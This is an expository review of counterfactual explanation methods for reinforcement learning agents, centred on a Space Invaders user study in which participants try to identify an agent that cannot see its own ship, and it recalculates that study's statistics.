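*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) presents COViz, a method that keeps the query state and changes the action. At each step of a simulated motorway drive, COViz forces the agent to take its second-best action and then lets the policy continue for seven steps. It then restores the simulation and continues with the agent's preferred action. A single video shows both futures, with a red rectangle marking the counterfactual car as its path diverges from the real car's.

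A drive contains far too many such pairs to watch, so COViz ranks them by

$$I(s_i) = \bigl| V(s^{\text{chosen}}_{i+7}) - V(s^{\text{alternative}}_{i+7}) \bigr|,$$

where $V$ is the agent's own estimate of future reward. Amitai and colleagues first tried ranking states by how differently the agent valued its immediate actions. In the states this picked out, the agent quickly returned to its original path, and the two videos looked almost the same. Using $V$ works better, but it could cause trouble with a flawed agent. If the agent badly misjudges a situation, its estimates may be nearly equal where the real outcomes differ a great deal, and the ranking would pass over that moment.

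Amitai and colleagues compared COViz with reward decomposition, which uses bars to show how much of each type of reward an agent expects from an action. Three agents earned different rewards for changing lanes, driving fast and keeping to the right-most lane. Participants watched four scenarios per agent and judged which of two rewards the agent prioritized. In the first study, each of 115 people saw one kind of explanation, while in the second, 49 people saw several. The table gives the share of correct answers.

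| Explanation | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Videos without counterfactuals | 0.31 | not tested |
| COViz | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Reward bars | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| COViz and reward bars | 0.64 | 0.63 |

The combination was significantly better than either explanation alone in both studies. COViz and the reward bars did not differ significantly. If each question offered only the two rewards as answers, guessing would score 0.50, and only the combination would score higher than that. Amitai and colleagues nevertheless describe both single explanations as better than random, so the questions may have had a third option.

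The reward bars also need an agent whose network estimates each type of reward separately. A tester given a finished agent without this design could use COViz, but not the combination of COViz and reward bars that worked.

People's opinions poorly predicted what helped them. In the second study, 57% ranked COViz first and 53% ranked the combination last, which one participant called too confusing. In the first study, the plain videos had the highest average satisfaction and the lowest accuracy, although the differences in satisfaction were not significant.

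### Continuous actions and systems outside games

The agents described so far all choose from a short list of actions. Other actions, such as an insulin dose or a pump's voltage, can take any value in a range, and changing a single one slightly rarely has much effect. Amitai and colleagues acknowledge this weakness of forcing a single action and suggest forcing a sequence of actions instead.

Dong, Zhang and Feng (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning*, look for such a sequence. Given a recorded trajectory $\tau$ with total reward $G(\tau)$, they want the smallest change of actions that would have earned more:

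$$\min_{\tau'} \sum_i \frac{|a_i - a'_i|}{|a_i| + \delta} \quad \text{subject to} \quad G(\tau') > G(\tau).$$

Dividing by the original action makes the change relative, and the small constant $\delta$ prevents division by zero. Dong and colleagues train a new policy that earns the usual reward minus a penalty for this distance. In their diabetes simulator example, a slightly different series of insulin doses over one hour raises the reward from 12.8 to 13.7. They can also impose rules, such as a fixed dose whenever blood glucose falls below a certain level.

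When a small change earns much more reward, the agent may have chosen badly, or it may have been unlucky. In Dong and colleagues' other test, a simulated spacecraft landing, the method found a better sequence for 81% of the recorded trajectories. Rerunning the original policy from the same starting points did so for 61%.

ACTER, which handles both discrete and continuous actions, starts from a failure, such as a crash, and searches for changes to the preceding actions that would have prevented it. To separate the effects of actions from those of chance, it first checks that each candidate change prevents the failure in a replay where all chance events, including the behaviour of other drivers, stay the same. It then tests the change under other conditions to estimate how reliably it avoids the failure. Gajcin and Dusparic illustrate this with a plant that died in sunny weather. Extra water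 on the first day might have saved it in that weather, but the advice is more useful if it also works in the rain. ACTER favours few, small and recent changes, because an explanation that the car would not have crashed if it had never moved is not useful.

A counterfactual trajectory can also show that behaviour which looks wrong is not a flaw. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *TalkToAgent*, study an agent that controls two pumps feeding four connected water tanks. When the target level of one tank changes, its water level first moves in the wrong direction, so an engineer might suspect a fault. With TalkToAgent, the engineer can ask in plain language what would happen if the pumps did the opposite, and a language model translates the request into a simulation. In simulation, the opposite behaviour removed the odd movement in this tank but made it worse in another, and control deteriorated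 overall.

The system also accepts requests such as "more conservative", which it turns into a smoother series of actions:

$$a^{\text{new}}_t = a^{\text{new}}_{t-1} + \alpha\,(a_t - a^{\text{new}}_{t-1}).$$

With $\alpha = 0.3$, a jump in voltage from 2 to 4 becomes a gradual rise through 2.6 and 3.02. If the user asks for an entirely different controller, the language model writes the code for it. A second model instance checks whether the code does what the user asked, since a mistake would produce a convincing answer to the wrong question. Kim and colleagues judged the explanations themselves and did not test them on engineers.

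Gajcin and colleagues adapted RACCER in two ways for the bike-sharing simulation mentioned earlier. One version looks ahead for actions after which the agent would decide differently, and the other changes the recent past. Both replace the tree search with an evolutionary algorithm, which keeps and varies the best candidates. This made both versions faster than the original, and looking ahead took about half as long as looking back. The researchers first had to modify the simulator so that they could reset it to any intermediate state. A real bike-sharing scheme cannot be reset this way, so its operators would depend on a simulation, and a state that is reachable in the simulation may not be reachable in the city.

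## From altered image to diagnosis

People have to infer an agent's flaw from a set of counterfactual states. Someone has to choose which moments to explain and which actions to ask about, and a display has to make the differences between the original and altered images visible. The viewer then has to combine many small differences into a claim about the agent, such as "it can't see its own ship". A poor choice at any step can hide a real flaw or suggest one that isn't there.

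### Choosing the moments

Both main user studies used a rule to choose the moments, because researchers choosing by hand could favour images that suit their method. Olson and colleagues scored each state of a Space Invaders game by the entropy of the agent's action distribution. If the agent gives one of its six actions a probability of 0.9 and splits the rest evenly, the entropy is about 0.49. If its two most likely actions have probabilities of 0.40 and 0.38, and the rest is again split evenly, the entropy is about 1.37.

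The paper doesn't say explicitly whether the rule preferred high or low entropy. It cites work by Huang and colleagues on "critical states", where one action is clearly better than the others, which suggests low entropy. The choice matters because a small change to the screen is enough to make an undecided agent switch actions, whereas a confident one may need a very different screen.

After selecting a state, the rule skipped the next ten time steps. Without this gap, the flawed agent's images might have bunched together, since its entropy was very low at the start of the game and higher later. But if a step is one decision by the agent, which covers seven frames in Space Invaders, the gap lasts only a little over a second.

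Huber and colleagues used an algorithm called HIGHLIGHTS-Div, whose name has nothing to do with coloured highlights. *From Actions to Words* (2025) gives its measure of a state's importance as

$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a),$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the agent's estimate of its future reward if it takes action $a$ in state $s$. If the estimates range from 2 to 10, a wrong move is costly and the importance is 8. If they range from 9.7 to 10, the choice hardly matters.

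The basic version of the algorithm keeps a fixed number of states and replaces the least important one whenever it finds a more important one, so the summary can end up with five versions of the same narrow escape. HIGHLIGHTS-Div instead compares each new state with the most similar one already in the summary, and replaces that one only if the new state is more important. Suppose the summary contains a narrow escape with importance 8 and a last pill with importance 3. Another escape with importance 5 would replace the pill under the basic rule, but HIGHLIGHTS-Div compares it with the first escape and rejects it. Huber and colleagues ran each agent for 50 more games and kept five states.

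Both rules rely on the agent's own view of the game, which is a weakness when that view is faulty. An agent that can't see its ship can't tell that a shot is about to hit it, so its estimates may be nearly equal just when seeing the ship matters most. *I Don't Think So* (2021) points out that two agents' summaries can also look similar even if one agent is far better overall, because both may consider the same states important and act alike in them.

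### Choosing the action to ask about

Many counterfactual actions lead to no visible change. Take the undecided agent above, which moves right and shoots with probability 0.40 and moves right without shooting with probability 0.38. Shifting just over 0.01 from the first action to the second reverses their order. CSE's generator then receives almost the same six probabilities as before and draws almost the same screen.

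Olson and colleagues found that the closest internal state with a different action often produced little or no change in the image, so they asked about the action that required the largest change in the Wasserstein code. They decided against letting participants explore actions freely, because people would need guidance to find the useful ones. They recognise that this limits the variety of counterfactual states viewers see and may give them a less complete picture of the agent.

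The rule still respects minimal change, because the search looks for the nearest state for each action. But viewers see the agent's most distant alternatives and learn little about close decisions. This is probably worthwhile for finding a blind spot, because an object that stays the same is more informative when much else in the picture changes.

In Ms. Pac-Man, moving into a wall has no effect, so Huber and colleagues used only counterfactual actions that would have an effect. In a corridor, the action was to turn around, and at an intersection it was a random new direction other than back. They showed one counterfactual state per query state to avoid overloading participants.

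### Showing the difference

Olson and colleagues placed three images side by side: the original screen, the changed screen and a copy of the original with coloured highlights. Clicking on the original played a short animation of the current and three previous steps, which showed some of the motion missing from a still image. They left out the word "counterfactual" because it had confused people in preliminary studies. Instead, the tutorial explained the idea with a self-driving car that would go straight rather than turn right if a fallen tree blocked the turning.

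To compute the highlights, they take the absolute difference between the two screens at every pixel,

$$m = |s - s'|,$$

blur the result, and lay it over the original in a single colour. They modelled the look on the saliency maps of *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017), but the two kinds of map measure different things. The highlights only measure how much the generator changed a region, and their calculation doesn't involve the agent at all. The tutorial nevertheless described them as showing "where the AI is looking for change to occur", so a participant had little reason to suspect that a highlight might mark a drawing error.

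Readers also need to see the changed screen next to the highlights. When an object moves, the highlights mark both its old and new positions, and the colour doesn't show which is which. In one Seaquest example, the highlight on a torpedo was too small to see at the printed size.

Huber and colleagues used a slider that blends the two screens. At position $\beta$, between 0 and 1, it shows

$$s_\beta = (1-\beta)\,s + \beta\,s'.$$

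People notice flicker easily, so moving the slider back and forth can draw attention to a change without added colour. But the slider blends pixels rather than moving objects, so a ghost that has changed place appears as two half-transparent ghosts when the slider is halfway along. The viewer also has to find the changes unaided, among the small errors the generator makes when redrawing the maze.

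The two studies also differed in how participants combined what they saw. Huber and colleagues showed all five states of one agent together and asked for up to two objects that mattered most to its strategy. Olson and colleagues showed ten states from each of two agents in random order, without revealing which agent each came from. For every state, participants ticked the objects (aliens, shots, ship or barriers) they thought the agent paid attention to. After they had gone through all the states, a table and a chart showed how often they had ticked each object for each agent.

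The tally therefore contributes to the diagnosis. Participants could not have compared the two agents while looking at the images, and people in preliminary studies felt overwhelmed when they could go back to individual examples. But the tally counts participants' conclusions rather than changes in the images. If someone always ticks "ship" because they assume a ship matters in Space Invaders, the chart they see will reflect that assumption.

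### Why an unseen ship tends to stay put

An object that the generator often changes probably matters to the agent, and the agent probably ignores an object that never changes while others do. For CSE, the second inference follows fairly directly from the training losses.

Split a Space Invaders screen into the ship's position $x$ and everything else, $r$. Olson and colleagues made the flawed agent by masking the part of the screen that contains the ship, so its action distribution $p$ depends only on the rest:

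$$p_{\text{normal}} = f(x, r), \qquad p_{\text{flawed}} = g(r).$$

Suppose for now that $x$ and $r$ are independent in the recorded games. For the flawed agent, this gives

$$P(p \mid x) = P(p),$$

and knowing the ship's position doesn't help the discriminator predict the action. The adversarial loss then gives the encoder no reason to remove the position from the scene code. The reconstruction loss gives it a reason to keep the position, because the generator cannot get it from the action distribution. To draw a counterfactual state, CSE holds the scene code fixed and changes only the action distribution, so the ship stays where it was.

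With the normal agent, the ship's position helps predict the action. For example, an agent whose ship is at the left edge has little reason to move further left. Training therefore pushes the encoder to drop the position, and the generator learns to infer it from the action distribution. Changing that distribution can then move the ship in the generated image.

GANterfactual-RL should behave similarly, for a simpler reason. Its discriminator learns to predict the action from the whole screen, and the ship's position doesn't help predict the flawed agent's action, so training doesn't push the generator to move the ship.

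The published images fit this account. In the counterfactual states of Olson and colleagues, the flawed agent's ship never moved. Huber and colleagues show examples from both methods where the flawed agent's ship stayed in place even when they asked for the complete opposite of the original action. With the normal agent, both methods moved or altered the ship only some of the time. The higher $\lambda$ that Olson and colleagues used for the flawed agent can't easily explain the difference, since a higher $\lambda$ tends to increase changes.

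The ship often stays put even in the normal agent's altered images, so a single image is weak evidence of a fault. For each agent, the invented tally below shows the number of images, out of ten, in which each object changed.

| Object | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Aliens | 8 | 9 |
| Shots | 5 | 6 |
| Barriers | 6 | 7 |
| Ship | 6 | 0 |

Agent 2's images contain plenty of other changes, so a weak generator probably doesn't explain why its ship never changed. If the ship had the same 60% chance of changing as Agent 1's, and the images were independent, the probability of it staying the same in all ten images would be $0.4^{10}$, or about 1 in 10,000. This suggests that Agent 2 ignores its ship.

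If each object had changed in only 20% of images, a zero would be much weaker evidence. The probability that a given object never changed in ten images would be $0.8^{10}$, or about 11%, and the probability that at least one of four objects never changed would be more than a third. Images from the same game also resemble each other, so ten of them provide less evidence than ten independent ones. A tester assessing a single agent also has no second column to show how often a ship normally changes.

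### When the inference fails

The assumption that the ship's position is independent of everything else is only roughly true. Its position results from the agent's earlier moves, which depended on earlier screens that looked much like the present one. The flawed agent's shots also start at the ship, so they can reveal its position indirectly. If the agent moves right for long stretches, "move right" will correlate with certain ship positions in the recordings, and either generator may learn to move the ship when the action changes. The viewer would then see the ship move and miss the blind spot.

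The same problem can make an object look important when it is only a by-product of the action. In a Crazy Climber example, the counterfactual state changes the position of the climber's legs, which Olson and colleagues interpret as the climber being ready to move up. The agent may well react to the legs, but this position may also just accompany climbing in the recorded games.

Objects can also stay unchanged for reasons unrelated to the agent. The barriers in Space Invaders can take damage, but they always stand in the same places. A generator trained on recorded games has no examples of them anywhere else, so it won't move them even if the agent depends on their exact position. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of the game with the barriers shifted by one or three pixels, a change that people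 often don't notice. Testing for such a dependence requires a screen like that, which ordinary play doesn't produce. A generator can also fail to change an object because it draws the object poorly or has learned to copy it from the scene code.

Even if a viewer correctly infers that an agent ignores an object, the agent may not be flawed. When Olson and colleagues trained an agent that couldn't see the barriers, it learned where they were and played as usual. An agent is also right to ignore the score counter. The viewer has to know already which objects a competent player needs, because the images can't show this.

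Real screens don't solve these problems. In the recorded screens that Olson and colleagues retrieved as a baseline, the flawed agent's ship often appeared in a new position. The ship stays still in the generated images because of how the generator was trained, and it can move when those images become perfectly realistic.

### Useful images that don't change the action

In tests by Huber and colleagues, the Space Invaders agents chose the intended action on CSE's images about as often as they would by chance. But in the study by Olson and colleagues, most participants who saw CSE's images identified the flawed agent. Huber and colleagues suggest that CSE is good at producing "action-invariant" states, in which irrelevant objects don't change. Strictly, CSE makes the scene code action-invariant, but the argument holds because an object unrelated to the action stays in that code and the generator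 redraws it unchanged.

Images can help identify an agent's blind spots without being accurate enough to pass the validity test. The claim "the agent would go right if this alien were gone" is false unless removing the alien makes the agent go right. The claim "the ship's position plays no part in the agent's choices" only requires the generator to have learned which parts of the screen vary with the action, even if it gets the size of the change wrong. If removing one alien raises the probability of moving right from 0.05 to 0.20 when another action has 0.50, the image fails the validity test but still shows an object that influences the agent.

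Low validity therefore weakens conclusions about changed objects more than conclusions about unchanged ones. It would weaken both if the generator had learned nothing about the agent, but in that case the ship should behave much the same in both agents' images.

The puzzle may also arise partly because the two studies used different images. Huber and colleagues trained CSE themselves and tested its images without motion. Olson and colleagues didn't report validity for the images their participants saw, so it may have been higher. No experiment has varied validity while keeping the still ship, which would test the explanation directly. Huber and colleagues also say their own method is similarly effective for identifying the flawed agent, but they base this on example images, not a user study.

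If the game's state can be edited, a tester can check a suspected blind spot without a generator, as in the saliency tests by Atrey and colleagues. Blüml and colleagues edit Atari games through the console's memory. Moving only the ship this way would leave the masked agent's action probabilities exactly the same. The generated images help earlier, when the tester doesn't yet know which object to move.

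### Which flaws leave a trace

The altered images work well for revealing that an agent is blind to an object, because the object can stay still while the rest of the screen changes. An agent that relies on a misleading cue is harder to detect, as a case from Pong shows. In Pong, two paddles hit a ball back and forth, and the computer opponent constantly follows the ball.

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built agents that choose their actions with a readable decision tree. The tree for Pong compared the agent's paddle with the opponent's and made little use of the ball. The heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle had a correlation of 99.6%, so the paddle was a good substitute. The researchers then made the opponent invisible while it kept playing, and both their agents and ordinary deep agents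 dropped to the level of random play. Importance maps had not revealed this reliance on the opponent's paddle, because they marked the ball and both paddles as relevant.

Two other papers support the same conclusion with weaker evidence. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* describes an agent that beat the built-in opponent over 95% of the time, although its saliency maps showed little attention to the approaching ball. The paper concludes that the agent had overfitted to that opponent. *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) describes agents trained on a custom version of Pong. The agent facing an opponent that moved randomly whenever the ball travelled away from it couldn't score above 15 points after 10,000 training iterations. The paper suggests that agents facing an opponent that constantly tracks the ball may use the opponent's paddle as an extra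 clue to the ball's position.

Counterfactual states would probably have missed the problem in Pong. In recorded games, the ball and the opponent's paddle almost always move together, so a generator would learn to move both when the action changes. A viewer would then conclude that the agent uses both, the same false reassurance that the importance maps gave. Separating the two cues requires creating a situation that doesn't occur in normal play. Removing the opponent from the decision-tree agent's inputs also fixed the flaw, and the new agent could play with or without a visible opponent.

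Wrong goals can go unnoticed in a similar way. Delfosse and colleagues recall that agents in the platform game CoinRun, trained with the coin always at the end of the level, kept heading for the end when researchers moved the coin. No screen recorded during training would show whether an agent was after the coin or the end of the level. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to her captured joey, but punching monkeys earns more points, so agents tend to stay on the bottom floor and fight. Such an agent sees the monkeys and reacts to them sensibly from moment to moment, so counterfactual states with monkeys added or removed would look reasonable. The joey might stay in place simply because it is a fixed part of the scene.

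A bad long-term plan is also difficult to see in a pair of still images, because each pair explains only one decision. Each move can make sense on its own even when the whole sequence achieves nothing.

Counterfactual states cannot reveal faults in situations that never come up in the recordings. Olson and colleagues took all ten query states for each agent from a single game, chosen because the agent cleared every enemy and avoided every shot. Results from Blüml and colleagues suggest what such a selection can miss. They changed 15 Atari games, mostly to make them easier, for instance by stopping all the traffic in a game about crossing a road. Human players improved in 13 of the games, but IMPALA, the deep agent that coped best overall, lost more than half its performance in 10. Some of these losses may come from unfamiliar images rather than from a specific misleading cue, but training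 on normal traffic would not have taught a generator to draw a road full of stopped cars.

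## Can non-experts find the flawed agent? The Space Invaders experiment

In a 2019 study, Olson and colleagues asked 30 people how well they understood a Space Invaders agent, before and after showing them ten counterfactual states. On a scale from 1 to 6, fifteen people gave a higher rating afterwards, eight gave a lower one and seven gave the same one (p = 0.098, one-sided). Even a clearer result would only have shown that people felt they understood the agent better. The researchers acknowledged that an objective measure would be preferable.

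For the 2021 paper, Olson and colleagues designed a task with a right answer: participants had to say which of two agents was flawed and what it couldn't see. The researchers decided against asking people to predict an agent's next action. Earlier work by Anderson and colleagues had found that people struggled to do this even with explanations, and sometimes did worse than random guessing, because an agent can succeed at a game in ways people find unintuitive.

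### Making a flaw that doesn't show

The task needed a flawed agent that still played well and whose flaw wasn't obvious from its play. The researchers tried hiding several parts of the game from the agent. An agent that couldn't see half of the screen played only in the other half. One that couldn't see the shots spent most of the game under the barriers. The researchers could not train an agent to play well with the aliens hidden, and hiding the barriers did not change how the agent played.

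They finally masked the part of the screen that shows the agent's own ship. The resulting agent was harder to train than the normal one and needed 160 million game steps, but its average score was almost equal.

The researchers therefore chose a flaw that people would struggle to see in the agent's play. They don't say they chose it because CSE could reveal it, but it suits the method well, since the ship, which the agent can't see, stays in the same place in CSE's images while other objects change.

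### The baseline

The 60 participants were aged 18 to 40 and were not experts in machine learning. About half were undergraduates, and the rest came from the local community. Thirty saw images from CSE, and the other 30 saw real game screens that a nearest-neighbour search had retrieved from recorded play.

To build this baseline, the researchers let the agent play for 25 million time steps. For each step $i$, they stored the screen $s_i$, the agent's latent representation $A(s_i)$ and the action taken, $a_i$. If the agent takes action $a$ in the query state $s$, the search returns

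$$s^* = \arg\min_{s_i:\; a_i \neq a} \lVert A(s_i) - A(s) \rVert_2 ,$$

the recorded screen that is closest to the query state in the agent's latent space and has a different action. Both groups saw the same query states in the same display, with highlights marking the differences.

Olson and colleagues blame the baseline's poor images mainly on a lack of close matches in the recordings. But measuring distance in the agent's own latent space causes another problem with this flaw. The mask hides the ship from the flawed agent, so two screens that differ only in the ship's position have a distance of zero, and the search doesn't favor the one with the ship in its original place. For the normal agent, moving the ship can change the latent representation, so the closest match is more likely to have the ship near its original position.

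This would explain why the flawed agent's ship often moves in the baseline's images, when a viewer needs to see it stay still. More recordings would not fix this, because the search would still ignore the ship.

The recordings also included random moves. These don't affect CSE, which learns from action distributions, but the baseline stores the action taken. If the stored actions include random moves, some retrieved screens would show an action that the agent's policy did not choose.

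### The six stages

1. After an introduction to the rules and the task, participants played Space Invaders for five minutes.
2. They watched a video of each agent playing a whole game, in random order and without knowing which was which. In both games, the agent cleared all the aliens and avoided every shot. The researchers had told them that one agent had a malfunction in its sensors. Participants then had to say which one, with "can't tell" as a third option, and whether it was blind to the aliens, the shots, the ship or the barriers. After this stage, they could no longer change their answers or watch the videos.
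3. A facilitator explained the display with the self-driving car example.
4. Participants examined 20 screenshots from the two games, ten for each agent, in random order. The instructions asked them to spend at least 30 seconds on each. They ticked the objects that they thought the agent paid attention to, and noted whether they had relied on the highlights, the changed screen or both.
5. The program revealed which screenshots belonged to which agent and summarised each participant's ticks in a table and a chart. It then repeated the questions about which agent was flawed and what it couldn't see.
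6. Participants wrote briefly about what had influenced their decision and how they understood the images.

### What participants answered

The table shows the number of people who chose each answer, out of 30 in each group. The last row, calculated from the published percentages, is the number who identified the flawed agent and also recognized that it couldn't see the ship.

| Answer | CSE, before | CSE, after | Baseline, before | Baseline, after |
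|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed agent (correct) | 17 | 27 | 19 | 14 |
| Normal agent (incorrect) | 10 | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Can't tell | 3 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| Correct agent and correct flaw | 0 | 18 | 0 | 5 |

With counterfactual state explanations, the share of participants who identified the flawed agent rose from 57% to 90%, and 60% of participants could also name the flaw. Nine people identified the flawed agent without knowing what was wrong with it. In an acceptance test, they could have rejected that agent but would have given its developers the wrong reason or none.

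With the baseline, the share of correct identifications fell from 63% to 47%. The number who blamed the normal agent stayed at nine, while five more people said they couldn't tell, so the baseline made the group less certain rather than more often wrong. That is a sensible reaction to confusing images. Olson and colleagues conclude that "no explanation is better than a bad explanation".

Before seeing the images, 36 people across both groups picked the flawed agent from the videos and 19 picked the normal one. If all 55 had guessed at random, a split at least this uneven would occur about 3% of the time, so the videos may have contained a hint. Everyone judged the same two agents from one game each, so the hint could have been specific to those games.

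Yet none of the 36 named the ship. If they had guessed at random among the four objects, about nine would have been right. They probably ruled the ship out because they had just watched the agent steer it past every shot. The people who saw CSE's images therefore had to overcome a false impression, so their 18 correct diagnoses are more impressive than they look when compared with guessing.

For the baseline, the paper compares the 17% of participants (5 of 30) who named the flaw with a chance level of 12.5%, a 1 in 2 chance of picking the right agent multiplied by a 1 in 4 chance of picking the right object. Guessing at that rate would produce five or more correct answers about 32% of the time. The five people may have learned something from the images, since nobody had given this answer before seeing them, but they may also have guessed.

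### Rechecking the statistics

The paper reports that both kinds of image made participants significantly better at identifying the flawed agent (p = 0.0011 for CSE and p = 0.0009 for the baseline). This can't be right for the baseline, because that group did worse after seeing the images.

Pearson's chi-square test measures how far observed counts $O_i$ are from expected counts $E_i$:

$$\chi^2 = \sum_i \frac{(O_i - E_i)^2}{E_i}.$$

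Using the baseline group's earlier answers as the expected counts and the later ones as the observed counts gives

$$\frac{(9-9)^2}{9} + \frac{(14-19)^2}{19} + \frac{(7-2)^2}{2} = 0 + 1.32 + 12.50 = 13.82 .$$

With three possible answers, this corresponds to $p = e^{-13.82/2}$. The unrounded value is 0.00099986, which becomes 0.0009 when truncated to four decimal places. The same calculation for CSE gives 13.62 and p = 0.0011, as in the paper.

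The test responds to any change in the answers, whether people improve or get worse. About 90% of the baseline's total comes from the increase in "can't tell" answers. The calculation also treats the earlier percentages as exact, although they come from only 30 people, and doesn't account for the same people answering both times.

Later in the paper, Olson and colleagues report different p-values for what appear to be the same changes. They give $10^{-9}$ for the rise from 17 to 27 and 0.1432 for the fall from 19 to 14, again with Pearson's chi-square test. They don't explain the discrepancy, and the result of the calculation above matches neither figure.

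McNemar's test is better suited to data where the same people answer a question twice. It counts only the people who switched between a correct answer and any other answer. If the images made no difference, switches in either direction would be equally likely. The paper doesn't report individual answers, so nobody can run this test exactly from the published data, but the totals limit the possible results.

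In the CSE group, ten more people switched to the correct answer than away from it. Only three people ended up without the correct answer, so at most three switched away. The possible splits therefore range from 10 against 0 to 13 against 3, and the two-sided p-values range from $2 \times 0.5^{10}$, or about 0.002, to about 0.021. The improvement is statistically significant for every possible split, but a p-value of $10^{-9}$ is impossible with this test.

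In the baseline group, five more people switched away from the correct answer than towards it. Even if nobody switched towards it, the p-value would be $2 \times 0.5^5$, or about 0.06. More switching in both directions could raise it to 0.44. The data therefore don't establish that the baseline images did harm, but there is no sign that they helped with this question.

Nobody had named the flaw beforehand, so everyone who named it afterwards must have switched to the correct answer, which makes an exact calculation possible. The last column of the table contains recalculations from the published counts, not results from the paper.

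| Comparison | p in the paper | p recalculated |
|---|---|---|
| CSE: correct agent, 17 before and 27 after | 0.0011 and $10^{-9}$ | 0.002 to 0.021 |
| Baseline: correct agent, 19 before and 14 after | 0.0009 and 0.1432 | 0.06 to 0.44 |
| CSE: correct flaw, 0 before and 18 after | 0 | 0.000008 |
| Baseline: correct flaw, 0 before and 5 after | 0.014 | 0.06 |
| Correct agent afterwards, 27 with CSE and 14 with baseline | not given | 0.0003 |
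| Correct flaw afterwards, 18 with CSE and 5 with baseline | not given | 0.0006 |

The last two rows compare separate groups, so an ordinary chi-square test is suitable. For the correct agent, it gives a statistic of about 13.0. The groups started with similar numbers of correct answers, 17 and 19 (p ≈ 0.6). The main finding therefore holds, but the paper reports no test for the comparison that supports it most clearly.

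The sizes of the effects are less certain. Among participants who saw counterfactual state explanations (CSE), the 95% confidence interval is about 74% to 97% for the share who identified the flawed agent, and about 42% to 75% for the share who named the flaw.

### What participants found useful

All 60 participants, including those in the baseline group, described the explanation as useful. Only one found the video useful. Such opinions are weak evidence that an explanation works, since the baseline group made fewer correct identifications after seeing its explanation. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) found a similar mismatch with four other kinds of explanation in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*. Their 100 participants' ratings of how well they understood an explanation did not correlate with how accurately they used it.

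The answers about individual parts of the display are more specific. Each group gave 600 answers, one per person for each of the 20 screenshots. The most common answer was "mostly highlights" with CSE (204) and highlights and changed screen equally with the baseline (236). One CSE participant used the highlights to see quickly what had changed, then checked the changed screen to see how it had changed.

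The highlights could confuse baseline participants because the retrieved screens often differed from the original in many places. One participant couldn't tell which image a highlight belonged to, and another didn't see how the changed screen related to the decision to move or shoot.

Some participants in both groups said the chart had strongly influenced them. One baseline participant had suspected that the flawed agent couldn't see the barriers, because the barriers had more damage on the side facing the ship. The participant dropped this idea because the chart showed they had repeatedly ticked the barriers as something that agent noticed.

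In total, participants in both groups ticked the ship less often for the flawed agent than for the normal one, but the difference was much larger with CSE. The baseline result is somewhat surprising because the flawed agent's ship often moved in the baseline's images. Those images may have contained other useful clues, or participants may not have treated every moving object as important.

Everyone saw the chart before answering again, so the study can't separate its effect from that of the images. Seeing a chart of their own ticks was clearly not enough for participants to match CSE's result, because the baseline group saw one too. But CSE might have done worse if participants had needed to remember 20 screenshots without a summary.

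### What the design leaves open

The small p-values suggest that other people who saw the same images would probably also do better with CSE. They provide little evidence about other flaws, because all 30 people in the group looked at images from one flawed agent, one normal agent and one generator for each. If that flaw was unusually easy to reveal with CSE, recruiting more participants would not show this. A study with ten different flaws and fewer people per flaw would test whether CSE helps people find flaws more generally, which is the more important question.

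Participants also knew that exactly one of the agents was flawed and that its problem concerned one of four objects, neither of which a person testing a single agent would know. The researchers didn't include a pair of normal agents, so the study doesn't show how often people would see a flaw where there is none.

A standard model from signal detection theory gives a rough idea of how much harder the task becomes without a second agent. Suppose each agent leaves an impression of how suspicious it is, these impressions vary in a bell curve, and people choose the more suspicious of the two. Then 90% accuracy corresponds to a separation between the curves of

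$$d' = \sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(0.90) \approx 1.81,$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The same person judging one agent at a time would be right in $\Phi(d'/2)$, or about 82%, of cases, if they made both kinds of error equally often.

If one agent in 20 were flawed, such a tester would flag 82% of the flawed agents and 18% of the sound ones, so only about 19% of the flagged agents would be flawed. These figures are illustrative, since the experiment tested many people on one pair of agents. But they show why 90% accuracy in choosing between two agents doesn't mean that 90% of the tester's warnings would be right.

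The tutorial may have made participants more likely to name the ship. Its Space Invaders example pointed out that the ship had moved under a barrier and that the barrier had been repaired. One of its self-driving car examples also included a change in the car's own position. These examples could have made participants reconsider the ship, which they had just ruled out after watching the videos. Both groups had a tutorial, so it probably doesn't explain the difference between them, but it could explain part of each group's improvement in naming the flaw.

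Olson and colleagues also used a higher $\lambda$ for the flawed agent's generator than for the other agent's. If this made the aliens, shots and barriers change more, the still ship would stand out more in both the images and the chart. The researchers knew which agent was flawed when they chose the setting. A tester wouldn't know this and would need to choose $\lambda$ by the same rule for every agent.

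The comparison between CSE and the baseline is also confounded because the two methods used different counterfactual actions. CSE used the action that required the largest change in its latent space, while the baseline used whichever different action had the closest recorded screen. In one published example, the flawed agent's original action is to move left and shoot. The counterfactual action is to move right in the CSE image and to move left without shooting in the baseline image. Whether the agent shoots may have little to do with where its ship is, so the baseline's choice of action could be less revealing even with a perfect image.

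Olson and colleagues explain that they wanted each method to perform as well as it could. CSE's images often showed no change for the closest action, while the baseline's images were already further from the original. Choosing the most distant action for the baseline would have produced very different screens and, they expect, worse results. This is a reasonable way to keep the baseline competitive, but it means that the experiment compares two complete procedures and can't show how much of CSE's advantage comes from generating the image.

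The researchers limit their findings to Atari-like images and leave open whether a generator would work as well in other visual environments. They argue that perfect realism may be unnecessary, since CSE's imperfect images helped more than the baseline's real ones. The experiment supports this for one flaw, but the two kinds of image differed in much more than realism.

They also leave the choice of moments and actions for further work, since participants couldn't explore the agent's behaviour themselves. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) describes ASQ-IT, a tool that allows some guided exploration. For a simulated motorway, a user can use menus to request clips in which a car starts behind another vehicle in the top lane and ends in the bottom lane. The tool finds matching clips in recorded play and needs no access to the agent's network.

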